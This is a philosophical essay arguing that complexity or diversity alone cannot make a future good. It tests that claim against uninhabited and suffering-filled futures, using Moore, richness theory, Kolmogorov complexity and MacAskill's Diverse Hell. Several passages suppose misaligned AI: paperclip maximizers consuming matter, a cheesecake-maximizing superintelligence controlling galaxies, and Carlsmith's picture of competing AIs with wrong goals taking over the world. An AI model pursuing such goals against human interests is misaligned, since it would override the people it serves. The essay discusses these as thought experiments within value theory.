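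The technologies on the list are also means to an end. We want fusion power because it would heat homes and run hospitals, while the machine would use it to make paperclips. A commenter on a later repost of the essay, *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, pointed out that a paperclip maximizer fills the universe with paperclips, not with paperclip maximizers. Once it had used up the other matter within reach, it would have reason to turn most of its own reactors and spacecraft into paperclips too. The complex process Tyler described might leave behind an extremely simple outcome.

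Suppose instead that the machinery lasts forever. Another participant in the original thread thought it quite possible that a paperclip maximizer would have something like pleasure and pain. If so, the future has at least one subject, and we should ask how good its existence is for it. If the machine feels nothing, the future is another version of Bostrom's society. One commenter imagined a future where several paperclip maximizers from different galaxies disagree slightly about what a paperclip is. The commenter thought this might be quite interesting but didn't want it, even if the paperclips were more elegant and interesting than human beings.

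Critics of such futures should probably stop calling them dull. Calling them dull implies that the problem is a lack of complexity, which is easy to disprove by listing technologies. If nobody in the future has a life worth living, critics can say so and still grant that the technology is impressive.

### Moore's two worlds

Some philosophers think a world can be good with nobody in it. Moore gave the best-known argument for this in *Hedonism*, another chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He was answering Henry Sidgwick, who had written that no one would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate.

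Moore asks us to imagine the most beautiful world we can, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and then the ugliest, a single heap of everything that disgusts us. Nobody has ever lived in either world or ever will, and nobody can ever see them. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. If we could do nothing more useful, he thought, it would be our duty to bring about that world and not the heap.

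Moore's argument is strong because it requires so little. He grants that we will never face this choice, that the beautiful world would be better if people were there to enjoy it, and that in practice some effect on conscious beings should always come before mere beauty. He needs only one case in which unseen beauty makes a world better, since that would refute Sidgwick's principle. Many people are somewhat reluctant to say that the two worlds are equally good.

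It is hard to know what this reluctance shows, because anyone who imagines the two worlds is in a sense looking at them, and finds one lovely and the other revolting. Stipulating that there are no observers may not stop us from reacting as observers. The legal scholar Michael Livermore rejects Moore's verdict. In *Valuing Diversity* (2024), he argues that there is no morally relevant difference between the two worlds, because worlds gain moral significance only through subjective experience. He says morality differs from other kinds of evaluation, such as aesthetics, in its concern for others who have an inner point of view. On his account, we can call Moore's first world more beautiful, but this gives us no moral reason to create it.

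Livermore's reply will not convince someone who shares Moore's intuition, because it starts from the principle that the intuition is supposed to refute. But Moore himself concedes in *The Ideal* that unseen beauty has value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the consciousness of beauty. The greatest goods he could think of were affection between people and the enjoyment of beautiful things. If he is right, step 2 of the test removes nearly all the value from a beautiful world, and what is left could hardly justify choosing an uninhabited future over an inhabited one.

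Moore's example also gives little support to the view that complexity is valuable. His ugly world may be as complex as his beautiful one, or more so, because a heap of assorted filth has no pattern that would allow a short description, while exquisite proportions might have one. So if we prefer the beautiful world, we aren't necessarily choosing the one with the higher Kolmogorov complexity. Someone could accept everything Moore says about beauty and still think Bostrom's society is worthless, for instance because its machinery is hideous.

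### Richness and organic unity

Defending complexity itself requires a theory on which some form of complexity is what makes worlds good. Environmental ethicists have developed several such theories to explain why destroying a forest or a species would be wrong even if no human ever missed it. Peter Miller, whose work Livermore summarizes, argued that natural systems are valuable partly because of their "richness", which includes both variety and unity.

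The philosopher Chris Kelly turned this into a theory of all value. Kelly (2014), in *Value Monism, Richness, and Environmental Ethics*, begins with the observation that we seem to value many different things for their own sake, such as people, paintings, knowledge and rainforests. He then argues that they must have something in common:

1. A more valuable thing deserves a stronger desire.
2. We can compare any two desires in strength.
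3. So we can compare any two things in value.
4. When two things are comparable, it is usually because they share a property. We can compare the temperature of a hand with that of a day in Miami because both have heat.
5. So valuable things probably share a single property that makes them valuable.

Kelly compares the search for this property to the history of physics, in which researchers reduced a long list of forces to a few. He thinks pleasure and well-being are poor candidates because they don't account for the value of an ecosystem, and that richness does better. Great works of art, living bodies and good scientific theories all bring a lot of variety into some kind of order.

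The fourth step is open to doubt, because values might be comparable because of how we weigh them and not because they share an ingredient. A haircut and a loaf of bread have comparable prices, but the only relevant thing they share may be that people will pay for them. Even so, the theory is attractive, partly because it would explain why a blank canvas and a canvas of random specks are both usually poor paintings.

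Kelly borrows his starting point from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that most value is a matter of how much organic unity a thing has. Organic unity increases with either the diversity or the unity of a thing's parts, if the other stays the same. The simplest formula for this is R = UV, where R is richness, U is unity and V is variety.

Kelly noticed that the formula fails if unity is just the lack of variety. If a melody's variety is the number of different notes in it, and its unity is one divided by that number, then a single repeated note has a richness of 1 × 1 = 1. A melody with twelve different notes has a richness of 12 × 1/12 = 1, and every other melody also has a richness of 1.

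Kelly's solution is to look for variety in the thing and for unity in its best explanation. In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ...), the numbers keep changing, but each one after the first two is the sum of the two before it, so one rule explains a great deal of variety. The explanation has to be a pattern of this kind and not a story about how the thing came to exist, because Kelly thinks the *Mona Lisa* would be just as rich if it had popped into existence at random. This improves on most of the measures discussed so far because noise gets a low score without a special exception, since there is no law-like explanation of which speck went where.

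Bostrom's society does very well on this measure. It has countless specialized modules, and a few standards and competition explain how they fit together. *A Theory of the Good*, Kelly's 2003 doctoral thesis, includes societies among its examples of rich things. The thesis also treats consciousness as rich, so Kelly can say that a society loses something when its members stop being conscious. But more machinery could make up for the loss. Suppose that a civilization like ours has a richness of 100, that 40 of this comes from conscious minds, and that the parts simply add up. Without the minds, 60 is left. An uninhabited society with twice as much of everything else would then score 120 and count as the better future.

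A richness theorist can accept this result, but doing so seems to count heavily against the theory. The theorist could try to avoid it by giving conscious minds so much weight that no amount of machinery could make up for their absence. The theory would then match our judgements about inhabited and uninhabited futures, but because of the special weight given to minds rather than because of richness in general.

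Another gap in Nozick's version is that it ranks two things by organic unity only if they are equal in diversity or equal in unity. Two real futures would almost always differ in both, and the version gives no way to compare, for example, a loosely connected civilization of enormous variety with a tightly organized one of moderate variety. Multiplying U by V settles the comparison only if someone can define a unit of each.

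Moore would have denied that any of these theories is true by definition. He held that after we learn that a thing is more evolved or more unified, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains. Critics have replied that a correct definition can be informative, so Moore's argument doesn't refute the theory. But we still need reasons to think that unified variety is good. The most popular reason is that the theory matches our judgements about cases, but for most people it doesn't match their judgement about Bostrom's society.

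### Where to stop handing out value

The philosopher L. W. Sumner raised another worry about environmental ethics. If every organism, species and ecosystem counts morally, we end up with "an indiscriminate distribution of moral standing". Moral concern becomes trivial when it extends to nearly everything, and it is hard to set a limit that isn't arbitrary.

Livermore extends this to theories that value diversity. Several of these theories apply only to living things. The conservation biologist Michael Soulé proposed that the diversity of organisms is good, and the philosopher Brendan Cline thinks that nature's "breathtaking designs" have a special value. But a sweet shop can also have a diverse stock, which raises the question of why diversity would matter among beetles and not among sweets. Livermore uses subjective experience as the dividing line, and builds on this a theory that values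 variety among experiences.

People who use complexity to defend a particular future face a similar dilemma. If they count only the complexity of living organisms as valuable, they need a reason for that restriction, and they can no longer use complexity to defend a civilization of machines. Otherwise, they must also count the complexity of sweet shops and gravel as valuable.

Mikkelson (2014), in *Richness Theory*, readily accepts the second option. He thinks that everything has intrinsic value in proportion to its richness, meaning its internal variety and harmony. Ethicists have repeatedly failed to find a defensible line between things that have intrinsic value and things that lack it, and he thinks this is because no such line exists. In his view, a human being still has more value than almost any other organism because it is richer.

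This answer is better than it may sound, because something can have value without having moral standing, and so Mikkelson doesn't have to say that anyone can wrong a pebble. Nor does it follow that a big enough pile of pebbles outweighs a person, since a pile of near-identical stones has little variety. His answer is much less reassuring about Bostrom's society, which has plenty of variety and order. Because the theory draws no line, it gives no reason to treat the loss of the last conscious being there as more than one reduction in richness among others.

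The feeling that a rainforest is good in itself doesn't settle the question either. Kelly says that a rainforest makes the world better whether or not it benefits humans, and many people agree. But rainforests are full of monkeys, birds and frogs, most of which probably have experiences. To test whether we value richness without subjects, we should imagine a planet with an equally intricate web of plants and microbes, where nothing feels anything and no animal will ever evolve. I suspect that many people would still be sorry to see it destroyed, but that far fewer would let a person die to save it.

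### Whether complexity guarantees consciousness

Some defenders of complexity may argue that the test describes an impossible situation, because anything as complex as an advanced civilization must contain some consciousness.

Good evidence links one form of complexity to consciousness in human brains. To measure it, researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull, record the brain's electrical response and compress the recording. A response that stays in one place or looks the same everywhere compresses well and gets a low score, while one that spreads widely and differs from region to region gets a high score. People score high when awake or dreaming, and low in dreamless sleep and under several common anaesthetics.

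Casarotto and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, tested the method on 150 people who could say, then or later, whether they had been having experiences. A single cut-off score separated the conscious states from the unconscious ones without error. The researchers then tested patients with severe brain injuries. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight or fluctuating signs of awareness, 36 scored above the cut-off. So did 9 of 43 patients who showed no such signs, which suggests that some may have been conscious but unable to show it.

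These results are valuable for doctors, but we can learn little from them about civilizations. Everyone in the study had a human brain, the one kind of system we already know can be conscious. The researchers could also check the cut-off against what people reported. We would not know whether to believe reports from a society of machines, since machines might talk about experiences without having any. Conscious brains respond in a complex way, but it does not follow that everything with a complex response is conscious. A telephone network might also respond to a disturbance in a widespread and varied way.

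The score also measures something much narrower than intricacy. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, but people with severe damage to it remain conscious. A large and intricate part of the brain therefore seems to contribute little to consciousness.

It is an open question which systems other than brains are conscious. The Global Priorities Institute asks whether consciousness depends on the chemistry of neurons, whether it requires a form of organization found only in brains, and whether a detailed computer simulation of a human brain would experience anything. Serious philosophers disagree on these questions. Supporters of integrated information theory identify consciousness with a kind of complexity, but they also hold that a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran. If they are right, an enormously complex civilization of ordinary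 computers would be the kind of future Bostrom feared.

Even if complexity did guarantee consciousness, it would only be a sign that a future has subjects in it. We would still have to find out how those subjects were faring before we could call the future good.

### Who chooses what comes next

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, responded differently to Bostrom's scenario in an online discussion. He thought that in the long run it doesn't matter very much whether the AI systems people build this century are conscious, and that how those systems think about the futures they could bring about matters more. In his view, if they share our aims, they will go on working out what is valuable and will create a world we would regard as good, even if they never feel anything themselves. If they are conscious but have quite different aims, there is no reason to expect their successors to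 be conscious and flourishing.

This argument is persuasive about priorities, because a century run by unconscious caretakers is very short compared with millions of years of good lives afterwards. But it doesn't support the idea that complexity makes a future good. Christiano expects the caretakers to produce a good world, and they can only do so if they have a sound view of what a good world contains.

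Another participant objected that Christiano seemed to assume that AI systems would share either all of our values or none of them. A system might instead pursue some part of our values that its makers had written down in advance, and then the makers would need to understand consciousness before they built it. Christiano agreed that anyone whose plan depends on getting values right beforehand should do so, including on questions about consciousness, but he thought we would be in deep trouble in such a world anyway. Such a plan could go wrong if, for example, the makers wrote down complexity as the goal and forgot to mention subjects. The system could then build Bostrom's society and would have no reason to put anyone in it.

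## Testing the argument on a complex future full of suffering

A complex future can have plenty of subjects and still be terrible, because subjects can suffer. A civilization could have thousands of languages, a long history and elaborate art while nearly everyone in it is in pain nearly all the time. We can turn any good future that a defender of complexity describes into one like this.

### Reversing the welfare

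The procedure starts with a future that everyone agrees is good:

1. Describe it in full, including how every experience feels, and score it by whichever measure of complexity the argument uses.
2. Exchange joys and pains. An hour of mild pleasure becomes an hour of mild discomfort, and a moment of ecstasy becomes a moment of agony. Leave everything else as it was.
3. Score the new future.
4. If the two scores are nearly the same, ask whether the two futures are equally good.

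Hardly anyone would say that they are. If the scores match, whatever makes the first future better is something the score leaves out.

The same procedure works on simple futures. The counterpart of hedonium is "dolorium", which Knutsson describes as hardware that produces as much pain as possible per unit of resources. He doubts Shulman's thesis that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient, and says that even if it were true, hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to create. The two substances might therefore need somewhat different designs, but both would be monotonous. Since dolorium would still be far worse than hedonium, simplicity can't be what makes a future terrible.

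### Why the two scores nearly match

For Kolmogorov complexity, we can prove that the scores nearly match, as long as a short program can carry out the exchange. Let x be a description of the good world, written as a string of bits, and let f be the program that exchanges joys and pains, so that f(x) describes the bad world. One way to produce f(x) is to run the shortest program for x and feed the result into f. The shortest program for f(x) can't be longer than this combination, so

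K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that covers the cost of joining the two parts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists this inequality among the basic properties of Kolmogorov complexity. Exchanging joys and pains twice restores the original world, so f also turns the bad world back into the good one. The same reasoning then gives a limit in the other direction, and together they give

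|K(x) − K(f(x))| ≤ K(f) + c

Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, derives a similar limit for any one-to-one program, which never turns two different inputs into the same output. A program of n bits changes the complexity by at most n + 2 log₂ n bits, plus a constant. The logarithmic term counts the bits that mark where the program ends. If the program that makes the exchange is 1,000 bits long, the limit is about 1,020 bits plus the constant. If the good world takes a billion bits to describe, the bad world's complexity is the same to within roughly one part in a million. Anyone who calls the good world good because of its billion bits therefore has to call the bad world good too.

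Switching to another measure is unlikely to help. Shannon entropy stays the same, because relabelling a source's messages one-to-one doesn't change their probabilities. Logical depth should barely change if the exchange can be computed quickly, since it then adds few steps to generating the description. Compression progress is harder to predict, because people in agony might learn more or less than people enjoying themselves, but a world of scientists who are both fascinated and miserable would score well.

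The proof depends on the program being short, which the usual wording can hide. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) states that a one-to-one computable transformation leaves Kolmogorov complexity unchanged up to a constant. This constant grows with the length of the program, because the proof attaches a copy of the program to the shortest description of x. For any two finite worlds, some program turns the first into the second, if only by ignoring the first and printing a stored description of the second. All finite worlds therefore have the same complexity "up to a constant", so the result is informative only if the program is much shorter than the descriptions of the worlds it connects.

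*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses a similar reversal to show how hard it is to infer what people want from what they do. The paper models a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Reversing both leaves the person's behavior unchanged. Someone who loves chocolate and is good at getting it behaves exactly like someone who hates chocolate but whose every attempt to avoid it ends in getting it. Short programs can carry out both reversals, so the two explanations are about equally complex, and a preference for simple explanations won't tell us which is true.

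Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this holds only in a reasonable computer language, since someone could rig a language to make one explanation extremely short. The same caveat applies to the two worlds. Wants are also different from feelings, so their result doesn't prove anything about pleasure and pain. But it does suggest that if the reversed world looked the same from outside, its inhabitants would constantly seek out whatever hurts them.

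### If pain shapes everything else

Many will object that pain affects what people do, say and remember, so perhaps nobody could replace it with pleasure without changing the rest of the world.

In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Cutter and Crummett point out that pain goes with avoidance, and that people who report a feeling usually have it. They think this match is strikingly fortunate and use it to argue that God exists. The reversed world lacks this match, since people there snatch their hands away from ecstasy and describe their agony as delightful. *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (2023) answers that on several serious views, a creature's physical state and behaviour determine what it feels. For example, if pain is just the state that makes a creature flinch, complain and stay away next time, the reversed world is impossible.

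Lee's reply to the similar objection about consciousness helps a little here. We can judge how bad the reversed world would be without knowing whether it is possible. But an exchange that the objector could accept would be better, and it would have to rewrite behaviour, conversations, memories and laws as well as feelings. The program for it might be enormous. If it took 400 million bits, a good world of a billion bits could have a counterpart of between about 600 million and 1.4 billion bits, and the claim that the scores nearly match would fail.

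The length of the program also depends on what pleasure and pain are. Ole Martin Moen's *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* describes the intuitive view that they lie on a single continuum. For example, eating the first four slices of bread might be pleasant, the next two neutral, and anything past the seventh painful. If this view is right, the program only has to change plus signs to minus signs. If pleasures come in many kinds with no natural opposites, the program needs a table that pairs each kind with a pain, such as the delight of getting a joke with some particular misery. But a table of 10,000 pairs at 100 bits each would take only a million bits, or 0.1% of a billion-bit description of a world.

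The Center for Reducing Suffering discusses views on which no pleasure is as intense as the worst suffering, perhaps because nothing is better than being perfectly content. These views do little to weaken the argument, because a program that turns a good world into a bad one needs a distinct bad experience for each kind of good one, but the two needn't be equally intense. Such a program is one-to-one, so Gács's limit still applies.

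If valence affects the whole structure of a world, we lose the pair of worlds with nearly equal complexity scores. But one complex, terrible world is enough to refute the claim that complexity makes a future good. We can make one by starting with any world of suffering and adding a sealed vault of coin-toss records that nobody will ever open. Each batch of records raises the world's Kolmogorov complexity by nearly the batch's full length, while everyone's welfare stays the same. If we measure logical depth instead, we can fill the vault with genomes. Under either measure, the bad world can score higher than any good world with a finite score.

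A defender of complexity might reasonably reply that the complexity has to be in the lives themselves, so sealed vaults don't count. But lives can be both complex and miserable. Wild animals, for example, lead varied lives that contain a great deal of suffering.

### Wild nature

Animals differ enormously in their bodies, senses and ways of life. Many also starve, die of disease or get eaten, often when very young. The diversity and the early deaths are connected, because natural selection works on populations that produce more young than can survive.

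A large female Atlantic cod can release several million eggs in one season. Suppose a pair produces only two million over their lives. If the population is stable, an average of two will survive to replace their parents, and the other 1,999,998 will die before they can breed.

How bad this is depends on which of them can suffer. An egg presumably feels nothing. Many biologists think adult fish feel pain, though some disagree, and a newly hatched cod a few millimetres long is an even harder case. About a million die early for each survivor, and nobody can yet check what share of them can suffer. If one in a thousand can, and each of those has ten minutes of distress before it dies, the total is 10,000 minutes, or about a week, per survivor. If all of them can, the total is about 19 years, which is longer than most adult cod live.

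These figures also ignore how intense the distress is and how pleasant the survivor's life is, and people disagree about both. In 1995, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used a model of evolution to argue that there is probably more suffering than enjoyment in nature. In 2019, he and Zach Groff found an error in the model, and the corrected version leaves the question open.

We therefore can't assert that wild nature is bad on balance. To find out whether it is, we have to know which animals have experiences and what those experiences are like, and we can't learn that by counting species. Some of the richness theories discussed above give a rainforest a high value without this information, which seems like a serious omission given what happens to most of the animals born there.

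Future people could spread such suffering well beyond Earth. Writers on risks of astronomical suffering (suffering on a far larger scale than any so far) worry that settlers might take wild ecosystems to other planets, or that a civilization might run detailed simulations of evolution with creatures that feel pain. Either future could contain billions of species and be much more complex than today's world. If most of the lives in it were bad, adding more planets would make it worse.

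### Diversity as a reason to leave predators alone

If wild animals suffer a great deal, perhaps we should eventually help them. Livermore imagines a "Managed Nature Program" that limits animal populations with humane contraceptives. The program would feed predators a protein-rich vegetarian diet and give them toys that resemble prey but feel no pain.

He compares this programme with better conditions for farm animals. Suppose that farm reforms reduce suffering by one unit per $1,000, and that we think this is worth spending. If Managed Nature achieves the same reduction for $800, counting all its side effects on welfare, we seem committed to paying for it too. Some people would still refuse, perhaps because humans have special duties to animals bred to depend on them, or because respecting wild animals means leaving them free to live their own lives.

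Another reason comes from Livermore's theory that variety among experiences is valuable. Wild animals have far more varied experiences than domesticated ones, so some of this variety would disappear if the programme left them half-tame. He concludes that this loss could count against Managed Nature even if it relieved suffering more cheaply than farm reform.

This argument should make us uneasy, because a gazelle killed by a lion doesn't benefit from the variety of the world's experiences, and its terror may be part of that variety. Whether the terror adds to nature's value under Livermore's theory depends on a distinction he draws later in the paper.

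### Two kinds of diversity

In the simplest version of the theory, which Livermore calls experience diversity, an experience's contribution to diversity depends only on how rare it is. A new kind of joy and a new kind of torture therefore contribute equally.

This violates the anti-sadism constraint, which says that a theory must never rank a world higher because someone in it suffers instead of living well. Suppose that a world's value is its total welfare plus a bonus for diversity. If one person has a good but common life, with a welfare of 10 and no bonus, that life adds 10 to the world's value. If the same person instead suffers in ways that nobody else ever has, with a welfare of −10 and a bonus of 30, that life adds 20. The theory therefore ranks the world with the suffering higher.

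Making the bonus smaller doesn't solve the problem. With a bonus of only 1, the theory still ranks an unusual life with a welfare of −0.2, which scores 0.8, above a common life with a welfare of 0.2. Any bonus for rare suffering will produce cases like this close to the line between good and bad lives.

Livermore instead proposes well-being diversity, which counts only the differences among positive experiences. Unusual suffering then gets no bonus, so the person's two possible lives score 10 and −10, and the good one ranks higher. A rare life can still rank above a common one that is slightly better, but both lives are good for the person who lives them.

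This version also weakens the case against Managed Nature. The terror of a hunted gazelle no longer counts in nature's favour, so only the loss of varied good experiences can count against the programme. The programme may remove some of these, such as a lion's satisfaction in a successful hunt, but better toys might make up for the loss, and animals that no longer starve might have new pleasures.

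Well-being diversity leaves open whether varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering. Livermore thinks the most plausible answer is no. If repeated suffering counted for less, a world where a thousand people endure the same torment might rank above one where ten people endure ten different torments. He wants a larger population of sufferers to count as worse than a smaller one even if all its members live the same life, and he regards this as a mild extension of the anti-sadism constraint.

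Variety then matters among joys but not among pains. Ben Bramble's theory about the value of pleasures within a single life has a similar asymmetry, which critics have called ad hoc. Livermore replies that treating joys and pains alike needs just as much justification, since well-being and suffering are very different.

### Diverse Hell and Uniform Hell

The philosopher Will MacAskill is less sure that variety in suffering is irrelevant. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft theory on which each additional near-copy of an experience adds less value, he describes two worlds that Satan might create:

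- In Diverse Hell, an enormous number of people each suffer their own distinctive form of torture. All of their lives are terrible, though some are slightly worse than others.
- In Uniform Hell, there are just as many people, and every one of them is a perfect copy of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell.

MacAskill's intuition is that Diverse Hell is worse, but he finds this less clear than the corresponding judgement about good worlds. He looks for support in traditional pictures of hell, such as Dante's *Inferno* and the Buddhist Naraka, which mostly show varied torments. He acknowledges that this is weak evidence. The torments may vary because each has to fit a sin, and some punishments, such as Sisyphus having to roll the same boulder up the same hill forever, are frightening because they never change.

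Uniform Hell also contains more suffering, since everyone there suffers as much as the worst-off person in Diverse Hell, and this is a reason to think it is worse. Livermore's preferred version of his theory, which ignores variety among pains, would therefore rank Uniform Hell as worse. Anyone who disagrees has to say that the variety of the tortures outweighs the additional suffering, even though no one in Diverse Hell is worse off because other people's tortures differ from theirs.

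Several readers found it implausible that varied tortures would be worse even if the total amount of suffering were the same. This comparison is easier for MacAskill because it removes the additional suffering from Uniform Hell. Even so, in his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, he says his intuitions are mixed and he only weakly feels that the diverse tortures are worse. He adds that his theory doesn't have to imply this. One variant distinguishes many types of positive experience but treats all negative experiences as a single type, so the variety of the tortures makes no difference. It is one of several formal options for negative welfare, and he considers the choice among them open.

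Neither side of this dispute supports the view that complexity is good in itself. One side holds that variety makes hell worse, and the other that it makes no difference. Someone who thinks variety is unconditionally good would have to say that the variety of the tortures makes Diverse Hell better in one respect, and the anti-sadism constraint should make us suspicious of that kind of judgement. If variety improves good worlds, its value probably depends on the varied experiences being good.

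### A wider spread of valence

In 2026, a critic of MacAskill's theory also worried that people who value variety might favour an ever wider range of valence, and with it a greater risk of severe suffering. Two lives can contain the same total welfare even though one is calm and the other swings between extremes, and the life with the swings seems to contain more kinds of experience than the calm one.

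For example, suppose a calm life has four periods with a valence of 1 each, while a turbulent one has periods of 9, −5, 6 and −6. Both lives add up to 4. If each level of valence counts as a different kind of experience, the calm life contains one kind and the turbulent life contains four. The turbulent life therefore scores higher on experience diversity, partly because of its two bad periods.

If only positive experiences count, a life gets no credit for its bad periods, but the turbulent life still wins by two kinds of good experience to one because its good periods differ from each other. A theory that passes the anti-sadism test can therefore still permit severe lows for the sake of varied highs. People who think preventing intense suffering matters more than creating happiness will find this hard to accept.

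MacAskill's theory avoids the simplest form of the problem because it doesn't count a difference in welfare as a difference in type of experience. If the four periods in the turbulent life are the same kind of experience at different levels of welfare, the swings add no variety. But the theory still faces a form of the problem if some kinds of joy are available only to people who also risk terrible lows. A civilization that wanted as many kinds of joy as possible would then have a reason to take those risks, and would need to decide how much suffering a new kind of joy could justify.

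## Supplying the missing premise

Complexity can't make a future good by itself, because an empty civilization and a civilization in agony can both be arbitrarily complex. But people who praise complexity may be thinking of something else that tends to accompany it. Five premises could connect complexity to value. Each produces a valid argument, usually for a narrower conclusion than its supporters want, and each fails under conditions that we can state in advance.

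### Premise 1: Novelty is part of a good life

A complex world may be good for its inhabitants because it keeps giving them new things to do:

1. A life goes better for the person who lives it if it keeps offering something new.
2. The people in this future have lives that keep offering something new.
3. So their lives go better than otherwise similar lives of repetition.

Yudkowsky worked out what "new" should mean here in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he lists boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, among the few most important human qualities. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers until the end of time would be repetitive, even if the shade of the pixels changed each time. Yet nobody objects to breathing the same way every day. He concluded that novelty matters at a middle level. The level below contains things we can't avoid repeating, such as breathing or obeying the laws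 of physics, and the level above contains things general enough to allow endless variation, such as thinking. At the middle level, an activity counts as new if it can teach us something that our earlier insights don't cover.

Whether a life seems new can depend on the level at which it is viewed. Yudkowsky imagined a conscious chess program that finds every game fresh until it becomes able to watch its own code run. It then sees itself using the same routines over and over to evaluate positions and sort moves. Its games are as varied as before, but its life now looks monotonous to it. Anyone who uses this premise therefore has to say at which level a life must be new.

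More novelty isn't always better, either. Yudkowsky also imagined aliens who get bored much more easily than we do. They might look at one day in one human life and never bother with the rest of us. To us, their civilization would seem needlessly chaotic, because nobody in it would play a game long enough to get good at it.

The economist Robin Hanson asked in the comments whether this described human boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. If they want a new car every year, they want it as a sign of status, not to learn from it. Another reader mentioned people who have played Mario Kart thousands of times and still enjoy it, and thought giving them something more elaborate would waste resources.

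One commenter replied to Hanson that most people's lives probably change more from year to year than an outsider would notice, and that a life as static as a video game would be unbearable. This is plausible, but it implies that a modest amount of change is enough for many people. A future full of contented bowlers would then be a failure only if novelty is good even for people who neither want nor miss it, which is a much more controversial claim.

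The premise also concerns novelty within each life, and this can come apart from variety across a world. Compare two worlds of 1,000 people who each live for 1,000 days:

- In one world, everybody lives through the same sequence of 1,000 different days.
- In the other, each person repeats a single day 1,000 times, but no two people have the same day.

Both worlds contain exactly 1,000 kinds of day. The premise implies that the world where everybody lives the same life is better, since nobody's life there is monotonous. It therefore gives no reason to object to a monoculture of copies of one long and interesting life.

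People who accept this premise risk counting novelty twice. Suppose a life has a welfare of 8 if it is repetitive and 10 if it isn't. Adding up everyone's welfare already includes the extra 2, so someone who then adds another 2 per person because the world is interesting has counted the same good twice. A further bonus makes sense only if variety is also good in some way that isn't a benefit to the people who experience it.

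### Premise 2: Variety is useful

Variety might be worth having for what it leads to:

1. We don't know which ways of living are best, or which dangers lie ahead.
2. A civilization with many ways of living is more likely to find the best ones and to survive the dangers.
3. So, for now, variety improves our prospects.

The gain in safety can be enormous. If ten communities live in the same way, and that way of life has a 10% chance of collapsing, there is a 10% chance of losing all ten. If they live in ten different ways, each with an independent 10% chance of collapsing, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion.

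Variety might also protect us against moral mistakes. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill point out that different theories of welfare give similar advice today, because money, education and health help people on nearly any theory. A very advanced civilization could create beings in constant bliss with no knowledge or friends, or beings who get everything they want and feel very little. If it relied on the wrong theory, it could miss out on most of the value it could create. An obvious response is to divide its resources among the theories.

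But hedging helps only under certain assumptions. If three theories are equally plausible and each values only a different kind of being, creating one kind gives us a one-in-three chance of getting all the possible value, while dividing our resources equally guarantees a third of it. The expected value is the same. Dividing is better if we dislike risk, or if extra resources bring diminishing returns. For example, if value grows with the square root of the resources, dividing them guarantees 58% of the possible value, while creating one kind still has an expected value of 33%.

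However strong these reasons are, they last only as long as the ignorance and danger behind them. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a superintelligent AI that wants to eat as much delicious cheesecake as possible. It controls a billion galaxies but can't calculate the best recipe in advance. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible cheesecake once. When the improvements became negligible, it would fill the remaining galaxies with the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. This would not be a mistake given what the AI wants, and its period of variety would use one billionth of its resources.

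A defender of variety can reply that people may never be certain about ethics and that new dangers may always turn up. That is a good reason to keep some variety for a long time, but it may justify only a small reserve, like the cheesecake-eater's one galaxy, and the defender usually wants the whole future to be varied.

Yudkowsky thinks that evolution gave us boredom because exploration was useful, but that we now want novelty for its own sake, just as people enjoy sex even when they use birth control. If he is right, many of us will still feel that something is wrong with the cheesecake future even after we admit that further exploration would achieve nothing. That feeling fits the view that novelty is part of welfare, or the view that variety is good in itself, but it can't support an argument from usefulness.

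### Premise 3: Variety is a sign of freedom

A visitor to a city where people dress, worship and earn their living in many different ways may suspect that nobody is forcing them to conform:

1. When people are free, they usually choose different lives.
2. When people are not free, their lives are usually more alike.
3. The people in this future lead very different lives.
4. So they are probably free, and in that respect their future is probably good.

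How much we learn from variety depends on how often it occurs without freedom. Suppose we start by thinking a society is as likely to be free as unfree. If 90% of free societies are highly varied and only 10% of unfree ones are, then seeing a lot of variety raises the probability of freedom from 50% to 90%. Now suppose rulers find out how outsiders judge them and start assigning their subjects different costumes, trades and festivals. If 90% of unfree societies become highly varied as a result, the probability falls back to 50%, and variety is no longer evidence of freedom.

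Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay for Forethought mentions two futures we would be badly wrong about if we judged freedom by variety. One contains clones who are happy and free, and the other contains a wide diversity of happy drones engineered for their roles.

Variety is also useful as a sign of freedom only to someone who can't check for freedom directly. If we know how people came to live as they do, the variety of their lives adds no further evidence that they are free. A person who is planning a future, not observing one, has no use for the sign and should aim at freedom itself, because creating variety doesn't by itself make people free.

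### Premise 4: Variety adds value among good things

Variety may have conditional value, so that it improves a world only when the varied things are themselves good:

1. The lives in this future are good for the people who live them.
2. A world of different good lives is better than a world with the same number of equally good lives that are all alike.
3. The lives in this future differ from one another.
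4. So this future is better than a monoculture with equally many and equally good lives.

This argument gives acceptable answers in both test cases. An uninhabited society has no lives that are good for anyone, and a society in agony has none either, so step 1 is false and the variety adds no value. Step 2 is the controversial one and needs its own defence.

In practice, people tend to forget step 1. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*. Some people are afraid that a single AI with the wrong goal will take over the world, and feel reassured if they expect many AIs with different goals instead. Carlsmith asks them to picture a complex ecosystem of machines that want as many staples as possible, machines that want as many thumbtacks as possible, and so on, all trading and fighting with each other. Perhaps this is better than a monoculture, he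 writes, but how much better? The variety adds value only if some of what the machines want is good.

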